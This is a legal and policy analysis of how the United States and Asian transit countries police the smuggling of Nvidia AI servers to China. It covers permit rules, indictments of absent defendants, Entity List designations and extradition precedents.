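On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that the export, transshipment and transit of US-origin high-performance AI chips would require a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010. Exporters also had to notify the authorities at least 30 days beforehand if they knew or reasonably suspected that the chips would be misused. The ministry said the rule was meant to close gaps, and relied on the Act's catch-all clause while it considered adding the chips to its regular list.

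A permit rule, unlike a fraud charge, can give officers grounds to act before the goods leave. A Malaysian customs officer who finds undeclared Nvidia servers at an airport can ask for the permit, as Taiwan's customs did, without first identifying a supplier who was deceived. The notice period would also give officers several weeks' warning instead of a few hours, at least when exporters comply.

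The term "US-origin" may be a weak point in the rule. Under customs rules, a product's origin is usually where it is made, which for most Nvidia chips is Taiwan. The ministry plainly meant to include Nvidia's products, but a defendant could still argue that the rule doesn't cover them. Defining the covered chips by their performance would be safer.

No public prosecution under Malaysia's permit rule appears to have taken place. The servers in the Singapore fraud charges and in Lui's case went to Malaysia before the rule took effect, so those shipments can't be prosecuted under it. Officers can also enforce a permit rule without a trial, by holding goods until the exporter gives up or sends them back, but the ministry has published too little to show how often that happens. The rule doesn't cover sales between two companies inside Malaysia, although the EAR may.

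### Japan and Thailand

Flying Tiger allegedly sent eight servers through Japan and tried to send 56 more. Lianhe Zaobao reports that the planners arranged to control a Japanese company and use it as a transit point. Japan is a surprising transit country because it is a close American ally and has restricted exports of chip-making equipment under its own law since 2023.

Jacobs suggests in *Taiwan just busted an alleged Nvidia GPU smuggling ring* that part of the reason is that a shipment of AI servers to Tokyo looks ordinary, since Japan has many data centres that may lawfully use such chips. Japan is also outside BIS's five-country licence rule. Japanese officials had not commented when Jacobs wrote in May, and it was unclear whether they were working with Taiwan. Japan could investigate the company and the onward shipment to Hong Kong under its own export law, but it has announced no such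 case.

Thailand has taken less public action, although American prosecutors describe a much larger diversion through the Southeast Asian company that Bloomberg identified as Bangkok-based OBON. No Thai prosecution of the company is publicly known. Thailand's main strategic-trade law, passed in 2019, covers weapons of mass destruction, and servers for a Chinese internet company do not obviously fall under it. The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions* reports China's objections to the new American rule but no response from the Thai government.

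A customs service that has never publicly stopped an AI server gives smugglers little reason to avoid its ports. Thai silence may not mean inaction, because police do not usually announce an investigation that has just begun, and Thai officers may be helping American agents without publicity.

### The local laws compared

The table lists the main charge or rule available in each country. Except for the sentences already mentioned, it follows the statutes as of the mid-2020s, and several governments are reviewing their rules.

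| Country | Law | What officials must show | Maximum prison term | Power to hold the goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Criminal Code: forgery and breach of trust | False documents, or an employee who violated his duties and harmed the company | 5 years on the charges against Chang | Customs can hold exports that lack a strategic-goods permit |
| Singapore | Penal Code: fraud by false representation | A dishonest false statement, for example about the end user | 20 years | Police can seize evidence and proceeds; customs can stop suspected strategic goods, including some in transit |
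| Malaysia | Strategic Trade Act 2010 | A required permit or notice was missing | Depends on the offence; decades for the gravest | The Act covers transit and transshipment |
| Japan | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | A listed item, or one under a catch-all clause, left without a licence | 7 years, or 10 if linked to weapons of mass destruction | Customs can stop unlicensed exports, but many goods that only change ships are exempt |
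| Thailand | Customs Act 2017 | The exporter evaded an export restriction | 10 years | Customs can search suspicious goods in transit |

Combining Singapore's long maximum sentence with Malaysia's control of transit would make enforcement strong, but neither country has clearly used both. Singapore brought charges after the servers had left. Malaysia can stop servers on the way out but has no public conviction to deter other traders. Taiwan has come closest to both stopping servers and deterring traders, with 56 servers in custody and eight people charged over the scheme, although the longest term prosecutors seek is only a quarter of Singapore's maximum.

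All of these laws are hardest to apply to goods in true transit. If a crate stays in the airport and leaves on the next flight, the only statement a local company has made about its contents may be a line on a cargo list. The servers that went through Indonesia and Japan passed through at least one more customs service after leaving Taiwan, and none stopped them.

### Why governments help or hold back

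American pressure is one reason for a transit country to act. In January 2025, members of Congress wrote to the national security adviser urging strict licensing for countries that would not crack down on shipments to China, and they singled out Singapore, according to Head Topics' *Singapore charges fifth person in Nvidia chips fraud case*. The arrests came a month later. Shanmugam said that an anonymous tip, which did not come from any country, had started the investigation, but the attention from Washington still gave the government a reason to treat the case as urgent.

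Taiwan depends on the United States for its security and had been under similar pressure for years. President Lai Ching-te promised in 2025 to address American concerns about export controls. When prosecutors announced the indictment, they gave a more local reason, saying the defendants had damaged Taiwan's international image and increased companies' compliance costs, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*. Taiwan sells servers worldwide, and its honest exporters would suffer if American suppliers stopped trusting local buyers.

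Singapore's police also appealed to the country's own interests when they announced the July charges, promising to "safeguard Singapore's integrity as a trusted global financial and business hub", The Straits Times reported in *Nvidia chips case*. This is consistent with Prime Minister Wong's position that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. A fraud trial protects Dell and Super Micro from dishonest customers, and any trading centre can defend that goal without siding with Washington or Beijing.

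China is the main reason for transit countries to avoid going further. It is the largest trading partner of Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and it regards the American controls as an abuse. After BIS announced the five-country rule, China's foreign ministry said it would take necessary measures to protect its interests, and its commerce ministry hinted at retaliation. A government can present prosecuting someone over a forged lease as ordinary policing, but if it copied the American chip thresholds into its own law, it would be choosing to deny goods to China.

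Sovereignty also makes governments careful about how they describe cooperation. Singapore police questioned Alice Huang, the chair of Megaspeed, in the summer of 2025 and kept her from leaving the country. The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times report, says that a US Commerce Department official took part in the questioning. Bloomberg's sources said BIS was not involved in the police action, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*. Both reports could be true if an American official took part in the questioning but Singapore alone decided to restrict her movements. This would suit both sides, since American investigators would get answers and Singapore would keep control of who may be held on its territory.

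Taiwan may be moving beyond this compromise. Taipei plans to align its rules with the American measures and is using other local laws in the meantime, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. If it adopts its own export controls on AI servers, with criminal penalties, prosecutors in Keelung could charge the export itself without having to prove that a supplier's employee had harmed his own company.

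## Charging people and blacklisting companies that stay abroad

American prosecutors can charge a suspect in Taipei but cannot arrest him unless he travels or another government hands him over, whereas Taiwanese prosecutors can detain him as soon as a court agrees. For example, Steven Chang, the Super Micro manager accused of helping divert servers to China through a Southeast Asian buyer, lives in Taiwan and has not appeared in an American court. The United States can still limit his travel, pursue his money, and cut companies off from American goods. Most of these steps require less evidence than a conviction.

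### What an indictment does without an arrest

An indictment is a formal charge approved by a grand jury, a panel of citizens who hear only the prosecutors' side. To approve it, they must find probable cause, or reasonable grounds to believe the person committed the crime. The U.S. Department of Justice lists three conspiracy counts against Chang. Conspiring to violate the export controls carries up to 20 years in prison. Conspiring to smuggle goods and conspiring to defraud the United States each carry up to five years.

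A judge can then issue an arrest warrant, which does not expire. Border officers will see it if Chang lands in the United States. The warrant has no force abroad, but American officials can ask Interpol, the international police organisation, to circulate a red notice, which asks member countries to find a person and hold him while the requesting country seeks his extradition. Each member decides how to respond, and many, including the United States, will not arrest someone based on a notice alone. Taiwan is not a member, so a notice would matter mainly if Chang travelled elsewhere.

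The indictment also keeps the time limit for prosecution from running out. Prosecutors generally have five years from the last act of a conspiracy to bring charges. The alleged deception of inspectors happened in December 2025, so without an indictment the limit would probably expire around the end of 2030. The limit does not run for someone fleeing from justice, but American courts disagree about whether a person who simply stays at home abroad is fleeing, so charging Chang in time means prosecutors do not have to rely on that exception.

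But prosecutors must keep trying to arrest a defendant after indicting him. In *Doggett v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court threw out a drug charge because the government had taken eight and a half years to arrest the defendant after indicting him. For about six of those years he had lived openly in the United States, apparently unaware of the charge. A defendant who knows about the charge and stays away has a much weaker speedy-trial claim.

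Prosecutors can also use the indictment to claim property as the proceeds of crime. Taking it as part of the criminal case requires a conviction, but they can instead bring a civil forfeiture case against the property itself. A federal statute lets the judge in that case refuse to hear an owner who is staying abroad to avoid the criminal charge. Chang could therefore lose any assets that American authorities can seize before a jury decides whether he broke the law.

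The same indictment puts pressure on the defendants in custody or on bail. Willy Sun, the Taiwanese broker who pleaded guilty and agreed to testify if asked, is under home detention in New York. Wally Liaw, the Super Micro co-founder, is due in court on 3 May 2027, according to EconoTimes. If Liaw goes to trial, Chang's absence could help either side, because Chang would not be there to dispute the prosecutors' account of his role or any attempt by Liaw's lawyers to blame him. If Chang came to court years later, prosecutors could not simply read out Sun's testimony from Liaw's trial, because Chang has a constitutional right to have his own lawyer question Sun.

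Finally, publishing an indictment alerts employers, banks and suppliers to the people charged. *US charges three tied to Super Micro Computer* (Singh, Freifeld and Nellis, 2026) reports that Super Micro put Chang on leave after learning of the charges. However, a seller who reads the indictment will know to avoid Chang but won't be able to identify the buyer, which is called only Company-1.

### Why the trial cannot begin

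Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 43 requires the defendant to be present when a felony trial begins. If he leaves after that, the court can continue without him. In *Crosby v. United States* (1993), a man charged with mail fraud attended pretrial hearings but disappeared before the trial started. The judge tried him anyway, and the jury convicted him. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction, holding that the rule bars starting a trial without the defendant. The rule applies even more clearly to Chang, who has not made a first appearance.

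The Court relied on the rule and did not decide whether the Constitution also forbids such trials. Congress could therefore try to change the rule. Some other countries allow trial in absentia, meaning without the defendant present. In 2009 an Italian court convicted 23 Americans in absentia, nearly all of them CIA employees, of kidnapping an Egyptian cleric in Milan. The United States never handed any of them over.

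Other governments have reasons to distrust verdicts from trials held in absentia. The defendant may not have known about the trial, and he had no chance to testify or help his lawyer challenge witnesses. The European Court of Human Rights has held that someone convicted without knowing of the proceedings must be able to get a fresh hearing. When Italy or another country seeks extradition after a trial in absentia, the country holding the person may treat the conviction as only an accusation and ask for the evidence, or for a promise of a retrial. American courts do much the same. Convicting Chang in his absence would therefore add little to the indictment's effect outside the United States.

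### Sealed and published charges

A judge can keep an indictment secret until the defendant is in custody. A defendant who does not know about the charge may fly to the United States for a meeting or change planes in a country that will arrest him. According to Nonpro Archive, prosecutors filed the Super Micro indictment under seal on 17 March 2026, and the court unsealed it two days later, the day agents arrested Liaw and Sun. Sun, like Chang, is a Taiwanese citizen, but he was in the United States. Once the indictment was unsealed, Chang knew he would be arrested if he travelled there.

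A longer wait might have caught him. If a suspect has probability *p* of visiting a country that would arrest him in any given year, the chance of at least one such visit in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 30 percent, prosecutors have a 51 percent chance of an arrest within two years. Chang managed an American company's Taiwan office and had ordinary business reasons to visit California, so 30 percent may be too low for him. But if a scheme is still running, waiting two years could let hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers through.

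Prosecutors could have published the charges against Liaw and Sun and kept Chang's in a separate sealed indictment. That probably wouldn't have hidden the case against him, because the public charges would have described his dealings with the other two. Secrecy works best when the person charged doesn't know that his associates are in trouble. Once agents have to arrest one member of a group, prosecutors may as well name the absent members too, since doing so warns others.

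Keeping a charge secret for many years also carries some risk that it will be dismissed, as in *Doggett*, because the defendant can say he never knew about it.

### How many defendants are absent

Between the start of the second Trump administration and mid-November 2026, the government charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments (Department of Justice, 2026). EconoTimes surveyed five cases with 14 defendants and reported only one defendant, Chang, as at large. He was still in Taiwan on 1 December, more than eight months after the charges became public. Neither count would include secret indictments.

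Only one defendant in 14 is absent, mainly because American prosecutors have mostly charged people they could arrest. The Super Micro announcement also describes a second broker, "Broker-1", who allegedly helped Sun prepare the dummy servers, and executives of Company-1 who allegedly helped produce false records. It announces no charges against them. The prosecutors may lack evidence, have sealed the charges, or hope that some of these people will cooperate.

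The Keelung case in Taiwan also has an absentee, the head of Flying Tiger. Taiwanese courts, like American ones, generally need the defendant present to try serious charges. Steven Chang does not appear to face charges in Keelung, where the defendant named Chang is the Nvidia manager.

### Measures that need no arrest

BIS can act against a foreign company without charging it with a crime. The Entity List bars exporters from sending a listed company controlled goods without a licence, which BIS usually refuses. A committee with members from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides which companies to list. The committee needs reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that a company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or might do so. It adds a company by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous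 vote, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024). One department can therefore keep a company on the list for years. A company gets no hearing before it is listed, but it can ask for removal afterwards.

A temporary denial order is faster and broader than an Entity List designation. A single senior BIS official can sign one, without hearing from the company, if it is needed to prevent an imminent violation. It lasts up to 180 days, but BIS can renew it, and has repeatedly renewed its order against the Iranian airline Mahan Air since 2008. A denial order bars the company from taking part in any transaction involving goods under the EAR, including selling them, whereas the Entity List mostly restricts what a company can receive.

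A denial order could help when servers are in a foreign warehouse and local officers have no grounds to seize them. If BIS names the owner in such an order, an airline or freight company that knowingly moves the servers also breaks US law. A large carrier with American business would probably refuse the job, but a local trucking company might accept it. BIS does not appear to have published such an order in the AI-server cases so far, despite the threat of temporary export prohibitions in its five-country rule.

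BIS can also seek a civil penalty without the accused person's cooperation. It sends him a charging letter, and if he does not answer within 30 days, an administrative judge can accept the allegations as true and recommend a penalty. The government can win a civil case against an absent person even though it cannot start a criminal trial without him. It may never collect the penalty if he keeps his money abroad.

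Freezing a bank account requires probable cause to link the money to a crime. An American judge can freeze an account in the United States within days but has no direct power over one in Taipei. EconoTimes reports that two accounts at Taiwan's Taishin Bank are frozen in the Super Micro case but does not explain who froze them. One way to request such a freeze is through the legal assistance agreement that Taiwan and the United States have had since 2002. American prosecutors can sometimes avoid making a request by seizing an equal sum from the foreign bank's own account in the United States.

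Companies that do business in the United States often settle. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over sales to Huawei, about 19 months after the last sale. It also accepted audits and a suspended export ban that BIS could activate if Seagate broke the agreement. A trading company with a rented office in Bangkok and no American business has little reason to accept such terms.

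The joint statement on Megaspeed says the Commerce Department has raised export penalties to eighteen times their level under the Biden administration, but it does not give the two totals. Eighteen times the Biden-era penalty on Seagate alone is more than $5 billion, so the new total would have to exceed that amount if the claim refers to total penalties.

| Measure | Evidence needed | Speed | Main limit |
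|---|---|---|---|
| Indictment | Probable cause | Usually months or years | No trial while the defendant is away |
| Criminal conviction | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | Usually years | Defendant must come to court |
| Entity List | Reasonable cause, based on specific facts | About a month once a department proposes a name | Leaves the company with the chips it has |
| Temporary denial order | Signs of an imminent violation | Days | Ends after 180 days unless BIS renews it |
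| Civil penalty | More likely than not | Months or years | Hard to collect abroad |
| Frozen account | Probable cause | Days in the United States, often months abroad | Investigators have to find the money |
| Settlement | The company's agreement | Often more than a year | Needs a company with American business to lose |

These speeds leave out the investigation that comes first, and a government can also delay for political reasons. Prosecutors indicted Chang three months after the December 2025 inspection. BIS took about two years or more to blacklist Megaspeed, although adding a company to the Entity List requires no more proof than an indictment does.

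### The Megaspeed listing

According to the joint statement, the Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring possible chip diversion. In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June. That month BIS agents and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. This account supports press reports that an American official took part in questioning her.

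The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Commerce paused its inquiry at Justice's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Little more became public until November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive and reports linked him personally to Alice Huang, who is no relation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained on 13 November that Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List. BIS added it ten days later, on the day Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang.

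The investigation had lasted "over two years" by then, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. The official statement gives only the year the investigation began, so it could have lasted anywhere from about 23 months to nearly three years.

BIS added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not say in the rule that any diversion took place. Goods already on their way had 30 days to arrive.

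Megaspeed says that it runs a lawful business and obeys the export controls, and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. It has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation, according to Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. The government has announced no charges against the company.

One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of the Chinese internet company Alibaba. In 2024 it lent money to Megaspeed through Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company that BIS also listed, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Speedmatrix had about $2.14 billion in assets and pledged its whole business as security. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous", saying Apex had never diverted restricted chips. That may be true, but BIS only had to find a risk. This low standard lets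 BIS act before servers disappear, but it makes mistaken listings hard to disprove.

Senator Pete Ricketts said the Commerce Department still had to explain why the listing took so long. A listing, like a published indictment, alerts a suspect to investigators' interest, but Megaspeed had known of that interest since the visit in June 2025, so secrecy cannot explain the following 17 months. Diplomacy may explain the delay. Washington had agreed a trade truce with Beijing in the autumn of 2025. BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025 and had held back from listing the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia also influenced how the department handled the case.

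It is also unclear how much the listing changed. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, argued that it would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips because BIS had left out Footnote 4, an extra designation that extends a listing to many foreign-made products. Most Nvidia chips are made abroad. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replied that the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips already covers them. That seems right for an H100 or a B300. Megaspeed had needed a licence for such chips since 19 November, but the listing made one harder to get, because BIS now starts from a presumption of denial instead of considering each application on its merits. McGuire's point is stronger for less powerful foreign-made chips that the advanced-chip rule does not cover.

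For Nvidia's chips, Nvidia's earlier decision to stop selling to Megaspeed probably mattered more. It came about a month after investigators asked for the sales records and needed no vote or published notice. DTL's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) warns companies that a supplier can end sales in this way before any government listing. But Nvidia could not stop Megaspeed from buying through resellers it did not know about, and a public listing warns those resellers too.

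### New names and the 50 percent rule

A blacklisted company can form another company and buy through it. The new company is a separate legal person, so the listing does not normally cover it, and an exporter that checks only names will find no match. Registering a company in Singapore often takes less than a day. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that listed companies have used affiliates this way.

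BIS can include a company's known aliases when it lists the company. The entries for Megaspeed's Singapore and Thai companies both give "7Road International" as an alias. But BIS has to find each new company and vote on it before listing it. The New York Times reported in 2024 that former executives of Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker, started a server company called Nettrix after BIS listed Sugon in 2019. BIS did not list Nettrix until March 2025.

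In September 2025 BIS published a rule to deal with part of this problem, usually called the Affiliates Rule. It would automatically extend a listing to any foreign company that is at least half owned by listed parties. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains that the rule counts indirect ownership and adds together the shares of different listed owners. If one listed company owned 30 percent of a Malaysian trader and another owned 25 percent, the total would be

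30% + 25% = 55%,

and the trader would need the same licences as its owners. Exporters would have to find out who owns their customers instead of comparing names with a list.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. The rule will return after that unless BIS acts again. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), the United States agreed to the suspension as part of the trade truce, in exchange for China suspending its restrictions on exports of rare earth minerals. Those minerals are used in motors, electronics and weapons. During the suspension, BIS still has to name each subsidiary it wants to restrict.

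The rule would miss many front companies even if it were in force. A blacklisted company could own 49 percent of a new firm and have a friend own the rest. Former employees could own all of it, which would make a case like Nettrix hard to catch. Blacklisting Megaspeed would not have covered Apex, which lent Megaspeed money but belongs to Alibaba. The rule would work best against large companies with published accounts, but it would also cover many harmless subsidiaries.

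### Whether to charge someone who may never appear

Critics call these indictments symbolic. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none has appeared in an American court. Chang can live and work in Taiwan without going to prison. A broker in China who is paid in yuan and never leaves the country loses even less. Publishing unenforceable charges could also show other smugglers how safe they are at home.

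Supporters reply that the charge affects the rest of a person's life. The United States has extradition treaties with more than 100 countries, and a defendant cannot know which of them would arrest him, so he has to consider the risk before every business trip, family visit or flight connection. Banks and international employers may also avoid him. These are serious losses for someone like Chang, who made his career selling an American company's servers across Asia. They might make other managers hesitate before helping a customer with false papers.

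Chang bears these losses even though no court has convicted him and the law presumes him innocent. He may be able to challenge the charges from home. In *United States v. Bescond* (2021), the federal appeals court that covers Manhattan, where prosecutors brought the Super Micro case, ruled that a French banker was not a fugitive merely because she had stayed in France. Her lawyers could then ask a judge to dismiss her indictment while she remained there. But Chang could be acquitted only at a trial, and he would have to go to New York for it.

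Indicting someone who stays abroad seems most worthwhile when the defendant depends on travel or American business, or when evidence from the case can help convict someone already in custody. Both are true of Chang. A charge is also harder to evade than a blacklist, because a company can start again under a new name in a day, while a person facing a warrant usually has to keep travelling on his own passport.

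## Arrest abroad, extradition and trial

The United States can bring a defendant abroad to trial if he travels to a country that will arrest and extradite him. Werner Bruchhausen, a West German engineer, ran several California companies from outside Munich and sold American electronics to the Soviet bloc. A Los Angeles grand jury indicted him in August 1981, but West Germany's constitution then barred the extradition of German citizens, so he could ignore the charges while he stayed at home. British authorities arrested him in May 1985, and he was extradited in June 1986, almost five years after his indictment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *W. German Who Sent U.S. Gear to Soviets Convicted* (1987). An appeals court later overturned his conviction because it rejected the prosecutors' theory of fraud.

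### From arrest to surrender

In extradition, one country formally surrenders a suspect to another for trial. If the suspect may leave soon, the process starts with a provisional arrest, in which police hold him on a short request that identifies him, describes the offence and confirms that a warrant exists. Treaties typically give the requesting country 45 or 60 days to send the full papers, and the suspect can ask for release if the papers arrive late.

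The formal request goes through diplomatic channels. It contains the indictment, the warrant, the relevant statutes and a summary of the evidence. A local judge then holds a hearing, but does not decide whether the suspect is guilty. In countries with British-style law, the judge usually asks whether the evidence would justify a trial.

The judge also applies dual criminality, the rule that the conduct must be a crime in both countries. Older treaties list the offences they cover, while newer ones cover any offence that both countries punish with more than a year in prison. Judges generally look at what the person did, whatever each country calls the crime. The Supreme Court of Canada took this approach in its 1992 decision on Charles McVey, the Californian whose computer was bound for the Soviet Union until customs agents replaced it with sand.

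This test is hard to apply to export controls. Suppose a broker ships H100 servers from a country with no chip controls to Shanghai, without the American licence he needs. He has committed no crime if the judge imagines the same shipment under local law alone, but he has if the judge also imagines that the country had a licence rule like the American one. The second approach would make almost any foreign embargo enforceable, so courts are wary of it. Swiss law goes further and bars extradition for offences against another country's trade or economic policy. In 1985 McVey was believed to be living in Switzerland, according to the Los Angeles Times.

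Prosecutors therefore add charges for other parts of the same conduct. A false statement to a seller can be fraud in nearly every country. Most countries also punish money laundering, although a foreign judge may ask whether the money came from conduct that was a crime in the judge's own country. A smuggling count is less reliable because it often depends on the missing export licence. The Los Angeles Times reported a laundering count in the case of Greg Lui, the California computer seller. Prosecutors did not need to extradite Lui, but that count could help them extradite an associate abroad.

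Many countries will not extradite their own citizens, even if the conduct is a crime in both countries. They usually offer to prosecute them at home instead, but that offer is of little use if local law has no matching offence.

Most treaties also exclude political offences, such as treason and rebellion. Smugglers who work for money rarely qualify for this exception, though their lawyers may describe the case in political terms. Bruchhausen's lawyer said his client was convicted because the United States considered him a political enemy, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). Even if this argument fails, it can delay extradition for a long time. Thai police arrested the Russian arms dealer Viktor Bout in Bangkok in March 2008, and in 2009 a Thai court refused to extradite him, partly because it considered the alleged offences political. An appeals court reversed that decision, and Thailand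 surrendered him in November 2010, 32 months after his arrest.

If the courts allow extradition, a minister usually makes the final decision and can consider matters the judge could not, including relations with other countries. Under the rule of specialty, the requesting country may then try the person only for the offences covered by the surrender, unless the surrendering country agrees to more. Prosecutors cannot, for example, use a fraud charge to bring someone to New York and then try him for an export offence that the foreign court rejected.

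### Why Bruchhausen's conviction failed

A second grand jury indicted Bruchhausen on 16 counts of wire fraud in June 1985, less than a month after his arrest in Britain. The timing suggests that prosecutors had extradition in mind. Britain's extradition treaty with the United States at the time covered only listed offences, which included obtaining property by deception but not breaking American export controls.

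A judge sitting without a jury convicted Bruchhausen on 15 counts in February 1987 and later sentenced him to 15 years in prison and a $15,000 fine. The facts resemble those in the AI-server cases. Bruchhausen's agents had assured American manufacturers that the equipment would stay in the United States, and company representatives testified that they would not have sold it to him if they had known the truth.

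The federal appeals court for California and other western states reversed the convictions in 1992. Canby (1992), in *United States of America, Plaintiff-appellee, v. Werner Bruchhausen, Defendant-appellant*, wrote that wire fraud requires a scheme to take property. The government claimed a property interest because it could confiscate illegally exported goods, but he found that possible future interest too remote. The manufacturers had received the full price and lost only control over where the equipment went after the sale, and he found no established property right in that control. He also applied the rule that courts should read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

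Judge Ferdinand Fernandez agreed with the result but thought the same facts could support a fraud conviction. He argued that an owner may refuse to sell to someone even at full price, so a buyer who lies to get around that refusal obtains the goods themselves by fraud. At least one manufacturer, Watkins-Johnson, had required a certificate that its equipment would remain in the country. Fernandez voted to reverse because the trial had rested on a mixture of theories, some of them invalid. The appeals court that covers New York had already accepted a similar view in *United States v. Schwartz* (1991).

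Two later Supreme Court decisions clarify the issue. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the Court held that a right to information needed for business decisions is not property. That rules out one theory in Bruchhausen's indictment, that he deprived the manufacturers of their right to make decisions based on the truth. But in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Court upheld the conviction of a contractor who lied to win painting work on public projects. It held that a material lie used to obtain money or property can be fraud even if the liar did not intend to cause a financial loss. Canby's emphasis on full payment now looks hard to defend, although *Kousisis* did not involve export-controlled goods.

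A prosecutor who has evidence of a false end-user statement should charge the buyer with obtaining servers by lying, not with depriving the seller of control over where they went. The seller's forms should show that the buyer's answer about the end user mattered to the sale, and a compliance officer should be ready to testify that the company would have refused the order if it had known the true end user. The charge of conspiring to defraud the United States in the Super Micro case does not require proof of a scheme to obtain property, because that crime includes using deceit to obstruct a government agency's work.

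Choosing the wrong charge is especially hard to correct after an extradition. Canby noted that Bruchhausen might be punishable under other statutes, but the rule of specialty would probably have required prosecutors to ask Britain's permission before trying him on the 1981 export charges.

### The Corezing case in Singapore

In the Corezing case, named after a Singapore trading company, one country's courts reached different decisions about people in the same indictment. American prosecutors charged four Singaporeans and an Iranian in 2010. They alleged that some of the defendants had sent 6,000 radio modules from a Minnesota company through Singapore to Iran, and that at least 16 had been found in unexploded roadside bombs in Iraq. Two of the Singaporeans, Lim Kow Seng and Benson Hia, also faced charges over military antennas shipped to Singapore and Hong Kong.

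Singapore arrested all four in October 2011. In August 2012 its High Court allowed the extradition of Lim Kow Seng and Hia on the antenna charges. It freed Wong Yuh Lan and Lim Yong Nam because the radio module charge against them did not match an extraditable offence. Lim Kow Seng and Hia reached the United States that December, 14 months after their arrest. They pleaded guilty, and in 2013 a judge sentenced Lim Kow Seng to 37 months in prison and Hia to 34.

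A court in Singapore, Lim Yong Nam's home country, refused to extradite him to the United States. In October 2014 he travelled to the Indonesian island of Batam, a short ferry ride away, and Indonesian police arrested him at the Americans' request. Indonesia has no extradition treaty with the United States, but its law allows surrender without one. It handed him over in 2016, and in April 2017 an American judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison, more than six years after his indictment.

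### Meng Wanzhou in Canada

Canadian officers arrested Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the Chinese technology company Huawei, at Vancouver airport on 1 December 2018 while she was changing planes. The United States sent its formal extradition request at the end of January, just inside the 60-day limit. Prosecutors accused her of misleading the bank HSBC about Huawei's control of Skycom, a company that did business in Iran. The alleged lie exposed HSBC to penalties for breaching American sanctions.

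Her lawyers argued that the case did not meet the dual criminality requirement because Canada no longer had similar sanctions on Iran. If the events had taken place entirely in Canada, they said, HSBC would have faced no penalties for breaching sanctions, so the alleged lie could not have put it at risk. On 27 May 2020 Heather Holmes, a British Columbia judge, rejected that argument. She held that the alleged crime was lying to a bank, and that she could consider American sanctions as a fact explaining why such a lie would put HSBC at risk.

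The same reasoning could apply to AI servers. A foreign judge does not have to enforce the EAR to recognise that a server maker risks penalties if a buyer lies about the final user. The court would still have to accept that exposing someone to such a risk can amount to fraud under local law.

The final hearings ended in August 2021, but Meng settled before Holmes ruled on extradition. On 24 September she signed an agreement with American prosecutors, accepted a written account of the facts and flew home, 1,028 days after her arrest. The prosecutors dropped the charges against her in December 2022. China had detained two Canadians nine days after her arrest and released them on the day she left, so Canada and two of its citizens suffered badly because it was willing to help the United States.

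Prosecutors did gain evidence against Huawei from Meng's admissions. A US judge ruled that the admissions could be used against the company, reasoning that Meng had been speaking about her work for Huawei and that the company could not disown her words while still employing her in a senior position, according to The Next Web's *Huawei CFO's admissions can be used against the company, US judge rules*.

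### Luring a suspect abroad

Investigators can also try to persuade a suspect to travel. In a sting, undercover agents pose as buyers or sellers to gather evidence. The sting becomes a lure if they also deceive the suspect into going somewhere he can be arrested. On 9 August 1987, a joint sting by the FBI and US Customs led to the arrest of four West Germans and an Austrian (Emery, 1987, *F.B.I. and U.S. Customs Combine in High-Tech Export Sting Operation*). The alleged offences included breaking arms and general export laws and making false statements to the government. American prosecutors could not expect to extradite the suspects, because West Germany and Austria did not surrender their own citizens.

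Agents posing as suppliers might insist on meeting in person to hand over goods or settle a price. They can hold the meeting in the United States or in a country likely to extradite, or arrest the buyer on the way. Chi Tong Kuok, who lived in Macau, tried to buy American military communications equipment. In 2009 agents arrested him at Atlanta airport as he travelled from Paris to Panama to meet an undercover agent he believed was a supplier. A jury convicted him of conspiracy, attempted export of defence goods and money laundering (Bybee, 2012, *U.S. v. Chi Tong Kuok*). Judge Bybee and his colleagues later ordered a new trial because the jury had not been allowed to consider Kuok's claim that a Chinese official had threatened his family.

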